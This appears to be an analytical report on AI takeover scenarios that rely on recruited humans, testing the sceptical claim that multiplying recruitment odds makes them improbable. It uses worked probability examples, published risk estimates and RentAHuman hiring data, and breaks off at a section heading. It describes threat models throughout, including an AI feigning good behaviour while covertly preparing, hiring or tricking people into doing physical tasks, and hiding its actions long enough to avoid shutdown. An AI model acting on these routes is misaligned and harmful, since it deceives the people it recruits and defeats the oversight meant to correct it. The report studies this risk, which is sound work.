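# AI takeover scenarios that depend on recruited humans: judging the conjunctive-probability objection

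## The scenario and the objection to it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes. Writers have described many routes to it, most of which depend on a human at some point, such as someone who accepts a delivery or rents a building. Sceptics object that people refuse, make mistakes, change their minds and tell their friends, so a plan that needs several of them to cooperate looks unlikely to work. The strength of this objection depends on things one can at least partly estimate, such as how many people a plan needs and how often people report a suspicious request.

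The wider worry about AI catastrophe has spread beyond specialists. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports public warnings from researchers at AI companies and a wide range of estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, put it at 10 to 20%, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99.99%. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, found that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, so the dispute is about more capable future systems.

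### What counts as a takeover

Estimates differ partly because people are measuring different things. Axios notes that some people who speak of "doom" mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales defines takeover more precisely, as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. This excludes cases where a human clique seizes power with AI as its tool, or where the world slowly grows too complex for anyone to steer.

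Bales separates three ways humanity might lose power. Under domination, AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people can no longer build decent lives for themselves, because they cannot get food and shelter or form social ties. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes, and this is what most writers on takeover mainly have in mind. Extinction would disenfranchise humanity, but so could a takeover that left everyone alive.

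The usual argument that AI will seek power, as Bales lays it out, has two parts. First, some AI systems will choose actions because those actions promote a goal, either because developers build them that way or because training happens to produce it. Second, money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek them. Bales doubts the conclusion and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. The objection about recruits assumes the motive for the sake of discussion and concerns only the execution, which is why published estimates that split the risk into stages give the motive its own stage.

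### Why software would need people

A program on a server has no body, so any AI takeover scenario needs a mechanism that takes the AI from running on a computer to controlling a lot of physical resources. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, posted in 2014 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, starts from this problem. The number of possible mechanisms is limited. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, concluded that an AI acting in the physical world would need either human assistance or generally capable robots.

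An AI would need people for more than taking action. The computers it runs on depend on power stations, cooling, spare parts and the staff who maintain them, and for now those staff are human. People also hold the property titles and offices that give most control over resources.

AI's dependence on recruited humans may not last. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots will one day be "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI. A takeover in a world full of such robots would require fewer people than the same takeover in 2026, so an assessor has to consider when the scenario is set.

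In this report, a *takeover chain* is a sequence of steps by which a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, would gain control. A *recruited human* is a person who performs a step for the AI, knowingly or not, because of pay, persuasion, deception or threat. A *role* is a step that a recruited human must perform, and *k* is the number of roles in the chain. An *approach* is one attempt to get one person to fill a role.

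### The classic chain

The best-known takeover scenario comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which he drafted in 2006. An AI that thinks far faster than any person solves a hard problem in molecular biology and orders components from commercial suppliers. One person, whom the AI has paid, blackmailed or fooled, receives the components and combines them into a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions. The AI uses this machine to build better ones until it has manufacturing technology that does not need human labour. Yudkowsky imagines this taking about a week.

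The recruit does one job, need not understand it, and has no further part in the scenario. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would want this because relying on human hands would limit a fast mind to human speed. To those who find that limit reassuring, he offers the analogy of a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through extremely slow arms. Its people would put all their ingenuity into getting faster arms. In the classic chain, the recruited human corresponds to the slow arms, and the AI uses that person once to get a faster way of acting.

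So *k* equals 1 in this chain, which is easy to miss when sceptics and defenders discuss recruitment in general terms. An objection about probabilities compounding across many recruits therefore barely applies. Anyone who finds the story improbable probably has stronger grounds for doubt in the molecular biology.

Yudkowsky presents the scenario as one imaginable pathway rather than a forecast, and says he might think of a better one given thousands of years. He introduces it with a warning about the conjunction fallacy, the habit of rating a detailed story as more likely than a vague one, even though "added detail necessarily reduces the joint probability of the entire story".

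MIRI called the scenario "one classic story" and asked readers for others, preferably ones that relied on technology ordinary scientists would expect within fifteen years. One reader replied that this was a call for scary tales in the dark, and that real analysis would begin with a couple of pages on the assumed level of technology, the AI's physical requirements and its motives. That seems a fair demand, because we can't usefully discuss the probability of a chain of events until we specify the world in which it happens.

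### Superhuman persuasion, or sheer numbers

The classic chain simply assumes that the AI finds its one helper. Two later arguments try to say why an AI could expect to.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the 2008 volume, treats recruitment as one use of a broader ability, social manipulation. *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards chosen actions. It need not start with this skill, because an AI that excelled at AI research could develop it. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI makes a robust plan and feigns good behaviour while it prepares covertly,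 then acts openly. Most recruitment would presumably happen during the covert phase.

For Bostrom, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A system that could out-persuade everybody else on Earth put together would have little trouble recruiting someone for a role, so anyone who grants that a system has this superpower has more or less granted that it could find recruits. Whether any system would have it remains open. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the summary quotes, doubts the step from intelligence to power in general. He points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without any spectacular gain in power. He suggests that a supercomputer might likewise compare to a person as an elephant does to a mouse, with a much larger brain but no spectacular gain in power.

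Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems would not need superpowers to take over. Suppose they can do only what a skilled person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. On Karnofsky's figures, which assume that the first one arrives around 2036, its developer could use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. This workforce would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, before it earns any money to expand. Karnofsky reasons that if that many skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, we would worry, and their physical absence would not reassure us much.

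These AIs run on servers that people can switch off, so human allies would hold property and equipment where the AIs would be safe from shutdown. Karnofsky's scenario involves more people than Yudkowsky's, which has a single helper. They also stay involved for months or years, and some would have to know whom they were working for. This gives the sceptic much more to object to than the classic chain does, but the scenario also has an enormous number of AIs available to look for recruits.

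### The RAND analysis

The most systematic sceptical analysis came from RAND in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate overheating of the climate, leaving aside whether it would try.

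They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not rule out the other two, though both looked immensely hard to carry out. Across the three cases the team identified four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the key physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade humans to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
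- the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. Vermeer adds that somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to. People who cite the study as a debunking tend to omit this concession.

The list concerns extinction, and takeover is a lower bar. An AI seeking control would not need the first item. It might not need the fourth either, since people under its control could keep running the power stations. The third item, which concerns recruits, is the most relevant to takeover. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, made the same general point in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, so the population lost control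 when about 0.01% of it had died. The group thinks an AI with stolen funds could "simply hire people to do any necessary tasks", but it offers no evidence about how often that would work and calls its own picture speculative.

The second limit is logical, because a list of necessary conditions gives only an upper bound on a probability. The chance that an AI has all four abilities cannot exceed the chance that it has the least likely one. A lower estimate requires multiplying probabilities, and people often multiply the wrong ones.

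### Multiplying and adding chances

Suppose someone is moving house on Saturday and needs a hired van and one friend to carry boxes. The move is *conjunctive*, meaning that it succeeds only if every step succeeds. Say that a van is available on 80% of Saturdays and the friend is free on 50% of them. Vans and friends are both harder to get on holiday weekends, so on Saturdays when a van is available, the friend is free 60% of the time. That 60% is a *conditional probability*, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. The chance of getting both is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives 40%, which is too low because it ignores the link between the two.

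Now suppose the mover can ask three friends, any one of whom would do. This part is *disjunctive*, meaning it succeeds if any one of several alternatives succeeds. If each friend is free 60% of the time when there is a van, and their schedules are independent, the chance that all three are busy is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. At least one is therefore free about 94% of the time, which raises the chance of a successful move from 48% to about 75%.

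If the three friends play for the same football team, however, a match on Saturday makes them all unavailable, and asking three may be hardly better than asking one. The match is a *common cause*, a single fact that makes many attempts fail or succeed together.

### The objection in premises

Sceptics mostly make the objection in passing. A reviewer of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which tells the story of an AI called Sable, remarked in The Spectator that a machine that needed to trick or bribe us "would be demonstrating its vulnerability: we could still pull the plug". The reviewer then moved straight on to Yudkowsky and Soares's answer, that a superintelligence would have many other ways out. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, felt that there must be "practical bottlenecks that haven't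 been entirely accounted for", but did not single out people as the bottleneck. A commenter on *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* doubted that an AI running a company would control it. The commenter thought the AI could negotiate a merger but could not hire scientists and tell them to start mass-producing a chemical weapon.

What follows is a reconstruction of the argument behind such remarks, and no particular sceptic has signed up to all of it.

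1. Some steps in the takeover chain need people.
2. Each recruitment can fail, or can expose the plan.
3. These chances compound from one role to the next.
4. A failure or an exposure ends the attempt.

A chain with more than a few roles will therefore probably fail, even if each recruitment is quite likely to succeed on its own.

The second premise contains two quantities. The *success rate*, *s*, is the chance that one approach leads the person to carry out the role. The *report rate*, *r*, is the chance that one approach leads the person to alert someone who could act. They need not add up to one, because many people who turn down an odd request never mention it. The fourth premise involves another, unstated quantity, the *stopping chance*, *d*, which is the chance that a report leads somebody to stop the whole attempt. On a strict reading of the objection, *d* is 1.

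The arithmetic behind the third premise is correct if recruitments are independent of one another. With one approach per role and an 80% success rate for each, a chain with five roles gets all its recruits about one time in three, and a chain with ten roles about one time in nine. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to genes in his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic: if a biological adaptation needs ten independent parts and half the population carries each one, only 1 organism in 1,024 has the full set. But recruitments may well not be independent. An AI that has already talked four people into helping is probably good at it, so its chance with the fifth should be higher than the initial estimate of its chance with the first.

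The fourth premise is the most important and has the least argument behind it. It conflates two kinds of refusal that have little in common. Someone who refuses and forgets about it has stopped only one recruitment attempt, but someone who refuses and calls the police may have ended the whole plan, although the police may also dismiss the call.

Defenders of takeover stories mainly reply to this premise that a capable AI could approach many people for each role and pursue several chains at once, so that only one chain has to work. Yudkowsky expressed an early form of this idea in 2008, when he wrote of an AI's options that "if one path is blocked, you choose another".

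## Writing out the chain and multiplying its steps

An assessor begins with one chain and one approach per role, because how much a second path helps depends on how likely the first was to fail. The assessor lists the story's steps in order, marks the steps that are roles, gives each step a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Most of the published disputes are about the probabilities people assign.

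### The product rule

For two steps A and B, the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the conditional probability of B given A. A longer chain works the same way. The third step's probability assumes the first two, the fourth assumes the first three, and so on. The rule holds for any steps, however strongly they influence one another, as long as each probability really does take the earlier steps for granted.

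If a takeover chain has *k* independent roles, each with the same success rate *s*, the chance of filling every role with one approach each is *s*<sup>*k*</sup>. This is the sceptic's calculation, and the table shows its results.

| Success rate per role | 1 role | 5 roles | 10 roles | 20 roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
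| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The chain's probability of success is very sensitive to the success rate for each role. With ten roles, a rate of 80% gives the whole chain an 11% chance of success, while a rate of 95% gives it a 60% chance. Few people can tell by intuition which of those two rates a recruiter would achieve. The chain has even odds at a rate of about 93%.

Each role is a step, so one person who runs five errands fills five roles. But someone who has already run four errands for the same employer will very probably run the fifth, so multiplying five 80% chances together would badly understate the chance that all five get done. The figures in the table fit five strangers much better than one person running all five errands.

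### Three outcomes of an approach

The simple product counts a quiet refusal and a call to the police as the same failure. Separating them gives an approach three possible outcomes:

- the person carries out the role, with probability *s*;
- the person reports the approach, with probability *r*;
- the person declines quietly, with the remaining probability, 1 − *s* − *r*.

Declining quietly covers anyone who ignores the message, says no and forgets about it, or agrees but never does the job. Some people would do the job and report it afterwards, but the calculation excludes them so that the outcomes don't overlap.

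Suppose a chain has five roles, the AI approaches one person for each, and each approach has an 80% chance of success. The other 20% could split in many ways, and the table compares two invented examples, one in which most unwilling people keep quiet and one in which most report the approach. Figures are rounded.

| How the other 20% split | All five roles filled | At least one report | A role stays empty, nobody reports |
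|---|---|---|---|
| 18% decline quietly, 2% report | 33% | 10% | 58% |
| 2% decline quietly, 18% report | 33% | 63% | 4% |

The product is 33% in both rows, but the chains fail in different ways. In about six of every seven failures in the first row, a role is left unfilled and nobody in authority has heard about it. An AI might then offer the role to the next candidate, as an employer would. In the second row, someone has raised the alarm in more than nine failures out of ten.

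If the AI can approach only one person per role, *r* doesn't affect the 33%, because a single quiet refusal is enough to leave the chain incomplete. It starts to matter once the AI can ask a second person. A sceptic who holds that a failure ends the whole attempt therefore needs evidence about *r* and the stopping chance *d*. Evidence that people often turn down strange requests bears on *s*, which can be low even when *r* is tiny.

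### Nate Silver's six stages

The standard cautionary example of multiplying stages is a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who edited the news site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Morris (2016) recalls in Fortune that Silver's team compared Trump to earlier flimsy candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann.

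Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference site about reasoning and AI, explains how Silver reached his estimate. Trump would have to survive six stages: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to at most 1 in 64, or a little under 2%.

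Trump won the nomination, but that alone doesn't prove much, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The odds in late March 2016 are better evidence. Trump had passed the first four stages by then, and Silver's method gave him a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, chance of passing the last two. Traders on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put it at 75%. Arbital breaks that down into roughly an 80% chance of getting enough delegates and a 90% chance of surviving the convention after that. Silver may have been right to start low, but he was wrong to assume that a candidate who had won four stages would still have only a 50% chance at the fifth.

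An attentive reader could have caught the problem in 2015. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) points out that every other candidate faced much the same obstacles. If each of the 17 candidates had a 1 in 64 chance, their chances would add up to about 27%, when they should have added up to 100%, since somebody had to win. An equal split would have given each of them about 6%, and Trump was ahead in the polls.

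An assessor can check a takeover estimate in a similar way, by making a second list of everything that must go right for humans to stay in control and multiplying the probabilities. Six items at 50% each would give humans less than a 2% chance of staying in control, which should raise doubts about both lists.

Silver published a long post-mortem in which he admitted that he never built a real statistical model and suggested that his starting estimate should have been 10 to 12%. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees with the admission and discusses the suggestion. Six stages at 70% each give 12%. Raising each stage from 50% to 70%, which would not have seemed outrageous in 2015, therefore makes the final answer about seven times larger.

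### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016, Yudkowsky used Silver's estimate to introduce what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a probability that is too low. He identifies three mistakes behind it.

The most important error is failing to use conditional probabilities. People estimate each stage's probability as things stand today, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have already happened. Even people who understand conditional probability, as Silver certainly did, tend not to adjust far enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one.

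People also treat a stage as required when it can be bypassed. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight in the sixth. In a takeover chain, a role may have a substitute, such as a robot or a service that the AI can use without special cooperation. Suppose each of five roles is necessary only 60% of the time, and the AI fills a necessary role 80% of the time. Then each step succeeds 88% of the time and the whole chain 53% of the time, compared with 33% if every role is necessary.

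Finally, people prefer middling numbers. Anyone who feels uncomfortable going above 80% will find every ten-step event improbable, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add steps. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* makes a related criticism, that Silver's choice of six stages rather than four or seven was arbitrary. Roles are less arbitrary than campaign stages, since each corresponds to something a person must do, but an assessor can still divide them into smaller steps. A recruit has to read the message, believe it, agree, start the task and finish it. If each of these gets 80%, the chance of filling a single role falls to 33%, although nothing about the recruit has changed. Splitting or merging steps should not change the overall estimate, so if it does, at least one of the probabilities is wrong.

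Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way at all, which seems too strong. He named Jeff Kaufman as an especially bad offender for estimating the odds that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. Kaufman's good reply, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that his probabilities were conditional all along, and that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step. He says these "conversion funnels" aren't perfect but do much better than a single guess at the overall rate. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post reports hearing from a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, that the top forecasters there used staged estimates all the time.

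Kaufman concedes that it is hard to update enough at each stage, and that his first attempt had so many categories for "other" problems that these alone gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing. Still, the funnel is an encouraging comparison for assessing recruitment. Silver had only one case to judge, Trump in the 2016 primary, whereas strangers receive millions of odd requests, so someone can measure how often they comply.

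The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answers most of this argument by pointing out that the product rule is true, so a staged estimate can only go wrong through its inputs. Either a listed stage wasn't required, or its probability wasn't properly conditioned on the stages before it. A critic who alleges a "multiple-stage fallacy" therefore still has to identify which number is wrong and in which direction.

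### When one success predicts the next

A comment on Kaufman's cryonics estimate shows what proper conditioning involves. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. The commenter argues that if they did go well, it would probably be because of something like cryonics having become a large and successful industry. In that world, nine of the ten remaining obstacles would be smaller than they look today.

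The same applies to recruits. Suppose an assessor thinks a future AI is equally likely to be a strong recruiter, which fills each role 95% of the time, or a weak one, which fills each role 30% of the time. If the chain has five roles, a strong recruiter fills them all with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, and a weak one with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. The chance of completing the chain is the average of the two, 39%.

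If the assessor averages first, the success rate is 62.5%, and the chance that five independent roles all succeed is about 10%. That is about a quarter of the correct figure, even though the average is accurate. With ten roles, the correct figure is 30%, but averaging first gives 0.9%.

The product rule gives the right answer if the assessor updates after each success, because every role filled is evidence that the AI is a strong recruiter.

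| Role | Chance the AI is a strong recruiter, given the roles already filled | Chance of filling this role |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 62.5% |
| Second | 76% | 79% |
| Third | 91% | 89% |
| Fourth | 97% | 93% |
| Fifth | 99% | 94% |

Multiplying the last column gives 39% again. An assessor who puts the first recruit at 62.5% should put the fifth at 94%, which would seem far too confident to anyone who hadn't followed the steps.

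In general, if all the roles share one unknown success rate *s*, the average of *s*ᵏ is never lower than the *k*th power of the average of *s*. An assessor who is unsure of the rate should therefore calculate the whole chain's probability for each plausible rate, then average the results. However strongly the roles depend on each other, the chain can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely role, which has a 62.5% chance in this example.

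Dependence also changes what the assessor is estimating. If the strong recruiter is only 10% likely, the chain succeeds about 8% of the time, and nearly all of those successes come from cases in which the AI is strong. (Averaging each step's probability before multiplying would give 0.6%.) Whether five separate people would cooperate then depends almost entirely on whether this particular AI has Bostrom's social manipulation superpower, or some weaker version of it.

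Scientific American notes that success at one stage of a campaign can lower the odds at the next as well as raise them. An AI might use up its most willing prospects early, or each recruit might make the next one warier. If the success rate falls from 80% for the first role to 75%, 70%, 65% and 60% for the next four, the chain succeeds 16% of the time, half the sceptic's figure. With billions of people to choose from, running out of willing ones seems a smaller problem for the AI than being bad at recruiting, except for roles that require rare access, where there may be only a handful of candidates.

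### Two published chains

For several years, people have estimated AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. An early example is the essayist Rohit Krishnan's "Strange Equation", modelled on Frank Drake's 1961 formula for the number of detectable alien civilisations. In *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, Krishnan (2022) estimates the chance of a frightening AI by multiplying nine probabilities: that it is really intelligent, has goals of its own, can act in the world, is uncontrollable, is unique, has an alien morality, improves itself, deceives people, and develops fast. His result was much lower than most other estimates.

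Multiplying nine factors at 80% each would give a probability of only 13%. Krishnan assumes that the factors are independent because each can occur without the others, as when an AI deceives people but remains controllable. That shows only that the factors are distinct, and distinct factors can still be correlated, as height and weight are. Krishnan isn't very worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, because he expects people to adjust each factor with the others in mind. But Silver's case suggests that even experts adjust too little.

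Some of the nine factors may not be necessary either. Karnofsky's scenario, with hundreds of millions of AI workers no more capable than skilled people, requires neither a unique AI nor one that improves itself. If an assessor had given each of those two factors 50%, removing them would make the final probability four times larger.

The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gives a more careful chain in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Max Harms, who researches alignment (getting an AI to have goals that fit with what people want) at MIRI, reproduces the chain in a long reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Bulldog lists five ways the world might escape disaster, each conditional on the earlier ones having failed.

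| Way of escaping disaster | Chance it works | Chance it fails | Chance that all so far fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds a superintelligent agent | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training produces an aligned AI | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods solve alignment | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut it down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

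The 2.6% is an estimate of AI doom as a whole, meaning that a misaligned AI kills or permanently disempowers everyone. Bulldog calls even this figure insanely high and wants the world to do much more about the risk.

### Harms's charge and Bulldog's defence

Harms thinks Bulldog commits the multiple-stage fallacy on all three counts. One complaint is about how the numbers are chosen. Bulldog says he takes "the outside view on each step", which means judging each step more by general experience of uncertain claims than by its details. Harms parodies this by applying it to surviving a century of superintelligence, which requires surviving each year. A 99% chance of survival sounds like a reasonable outside view for any one year, but over a hundred years it leaves a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Multiplying a vague but modest-sounding number enough times will therefore produce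 either optimism or despair, depending on which outcome the assessor has split into stages.

Harms's most damaging complaint is about double counting. The third stage is supposed to cover the case where ordinary training has failed to produce an aligned AI. Yet Bulldog's reasons for optimism at that stage include largely the same methods: directing the AI's drives through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the behaviour they want, and training it in many environments.

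To estimate how much this matters, suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of the two rounds of effort works 95% of the time if alignment is easy and 45% if it is hard. Before the first round, each has a 70% chance of working. If the first round fails, alignment is probably hard, and the second round's chance drops to 49%. Using 49% instead of 70% for the third stage raises Bulldog's total from 2.6% to 4.4%.

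Harms also applies the method to the fourth stage, the near miss, and splits it into five things that must all happen for a shutdown to save anyone. At 80% each, their combined probability is about one in three, well short of Bulldog's 60%. Using one in three would also bring the total to 4.4%, and making both changes would bring it to about 7%. As an estimate, this is no better than the one Harms is attacking, since the five things surely depend on one another. But it does show that Bulldog's 60% combines just as many steps as the story he doubts, without listing them.

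Harms lists three missing routes: people deliberately misusing an aligned AI, a gradual loss of human influence, and a single rogue system among many well-behaved ones. Bulldog does consider misuse separately and gives it about 8%, three times his figure for misalignment. Harms's criticism about missing routes is weaker when the subject is only takeover, because Bales's definition of takeover excludes misuse by a human clique and gradual loss of control.

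Bulldog had anticipated this accusation. He replies that he explicitly conditions each stage on the failure of the others, and that his stages differ from Silver's. Once Trump had passed three stages, he was likely to pass the rest, whereas a world that has built misaligned AI might still notice in time, or the AI might still be unable to win. He adds that people also make the opposite error, the conjunction fallacy, when they forget to multiply. The host of the podcast Doom Debates made the same accusation to him in person in *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), but later admitted in a comment on Harms's essay to having been unable to identify what was wrong with the stages.

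Conditioning is the proper remedy, as Bulldog says, but Harms is right that Bulldog hasn't fully applied it at the third stage. Merging stages makes this easier to see. Bulldog's two alignment stages together amount to 91% confidence that alignment works out, and his last four stages to 97% confidence that things go well once somebody has built a superintelligent agent. Some people would happily defend those figures. Others would accept 70% for each alignment stage but reject 91% for the two combined, and they should revise one of those judgments.

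Even so, the corrections only raise the total from 2.6% to perhaps 7%, far below the near-certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The 2.6% figure also falls between two estimates cited by a commenter on Harms's essay, a median of 5% in a large survey of AI experts and a risk below 1% from expert forecasters. The rest of the disagreement is about whether present training methods can produce an aligned AI, which Harms calls the "least tractable" part of the dispute. Harms also concedes reading Bulldog's references to one training method too narrowly, when Bulldog probably meant current methods in general. This weakens Harms's case against the second stage but strengthens the charge of double counting, since on the broader reading even more of the third-stage methods have already failed.

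Bulldog includes recruited humans in the last stage of his chain rather than giving them a separate one. Of that stage, he told Harms by email that "some humans will do some AI bidding" and that he doubted whether this would get the AI far enough. If a sceptic replaced Bulldog's 80% there with the 33% from five recruitments, the total would fall from 2.6% to 1.1%. If the AI were certain to find all the help it needed and to win, the total would rise only to 3.2%. Either change would alter his estimate by less than a factor of three, because most of his optimism comes from the earlier stages.

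A sceptic who made that replacement would also have to be careful about what the 33% includes. The fifth and last stage of Bulldog's chain is already conditional on nobody having caught the AI and shut it down. An AI that has got that far has either not approached many people yet or has approached people who didn't report it, or whose reports came to nothing. The risk of exposure during those earlier approaches belongs in the fourth stage, and including it again in the fifth would be the same kind of double counting that Harms found in the third.

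## Estimating whether a recruited person will do the task

The 80% success rate in many of the calculations above was only an example. Estimating *s* requires evidence about how people respond when an AI asks them to do something, and most of the useful evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. Some of it comes from a website where software hires people for odd jobs, and some from experiments in which a chatbot tries to get people to sign, donate or install something.

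### What the recruit knows

A person who thinks they are collecting a parcel for $25 will respond very differently from one who knows that the parcel will help an AI seize power. The first is an *unknowing helper*, who sees an ordinary job and weighs the pay against the trouble. The second, if they still do the task, is a *knowing helper*, who acts out of conviction, greed or fear. The one recruit in Yudkowsky's classic chain could be either, but Karnofsky's scenario needs at least some knowing helpers.

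If recruited people don't know what the task is for, the chance that they will do it can be estimated from how reliably people do ordinary paid errands, and the AI's persuasiveness hardly matters. If they do know, the estimate depends on how often people agree to take part in something terrible when a stranger asks, and there is much less evidence about that.

People can also know that their employer is an AI without knowing what the work is for. Knowing that the employer is an AI doesn't seem, by itself, to put everyone off. Evan Ratliff, who had AI agents supervise a human employee, told Scientific American that everyone who applied for the job knew about the agents beforehand. Hundreds of thousands of people have signed up to RentAHuman, a website that advertised AI employers as its main attraction.

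### A marketplace for hiring humans

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4, in a test before its release, got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People still cite the episode, but it involved one worker and one trivial task, so we can't use it to estimate how often recruited people will do what they're asked.

RentAHuman offers far more data. It lets AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, hire people for jobs in the physical world. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that more than 145,000 people had offered their services within days.

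For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 listings publicly visible on the site on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the median listing had 29 applications. Many listings were for more than one worker, bringing the total to 12,049 places. Yet only 37 listings (12.2%) were marked "completed".

That 12.2% is not a success rate, because the site was less than three weeks old and 55.4% of the listings were still open. Of the 87 listings that requesters had completed or cancelled, 43% were completed. Even that figure is weak evidence of success, because 35 of the 37 completed listings showed no places filled. Requesters can close a listing by hand, whether or not anyone has done the work.

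The paper's totals are also inconsistent. It gives 50,953 applications at one point and 29,953 at another, and the share of places filled comes out at either 2.4% or 0.8%. On any of these figures, applicants far outnumbered hires. In February 2026, plenty of people were willing to work, but too few employers followed through.

One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. The requester therefore got the work done without the site recording a hire. Completion figures can miss work that people did, as well as include work that nobody did.

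An assessor has to decide what counts as an approach, as the same data show. If showing someone a listing is an approach, then *s* can't be higher than the 5% to 9% of views that led to an application (the range reflects the two totals). If the approach begins when a requester picks an applicant, *s* could be as high as for any other paid errand, though Mehta and Deshkumar's data can't confirm this. Either definition works if the assessor uses it consistently, since the one that gives a lower rate per approach also counts more approaches.

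### Who was doing the hiring

Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the listings, or 32.7%, came through programmatic channels, which let software post a listing without using the web page. The site's server marks each poster's ID according to the channel, so posters can't set the mark themselves. The researchers call 32.7% a lower bound, because a program that operates a web browser would look like a person.

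But it is a lower bound on automation, and automation doesn't always mean that an AI is making the decisions. A person can write a script that posts listings, or approve each action an AI agent takes. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some listings asked for results to be sent to an address on the poster's own computer, which makes sense only if a program was running there to receive them. These are good signs that software was involved, but they don't show who decided what to ask for. The researchers say they directly observed people using the site for abuse, but have only suggestive evidence of agents going beyond what their owners wanted.

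Workers had even less information. The site described 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used programmatic channels. *Rent a human*, from heise online, likewise notes that people write some of the requests themselves, and that some of the stranger tasks were probably posted to feed the hype about AI agents.

A larger audit three months later also can't show how often workers did the tasks, because it covers what the listings asked for. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and judged that 779 of them advertised real tasks. Of these, 72 carried an agent or bot label and were posted under only 20 displayed names. YeckehZaare warns that the labels don't establish who designed or controlled a task. About half the tasks required someone to act in the physical world. Requesters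 had already cancelled 404 of the 779.

### A reporter's trial, and what became of the site

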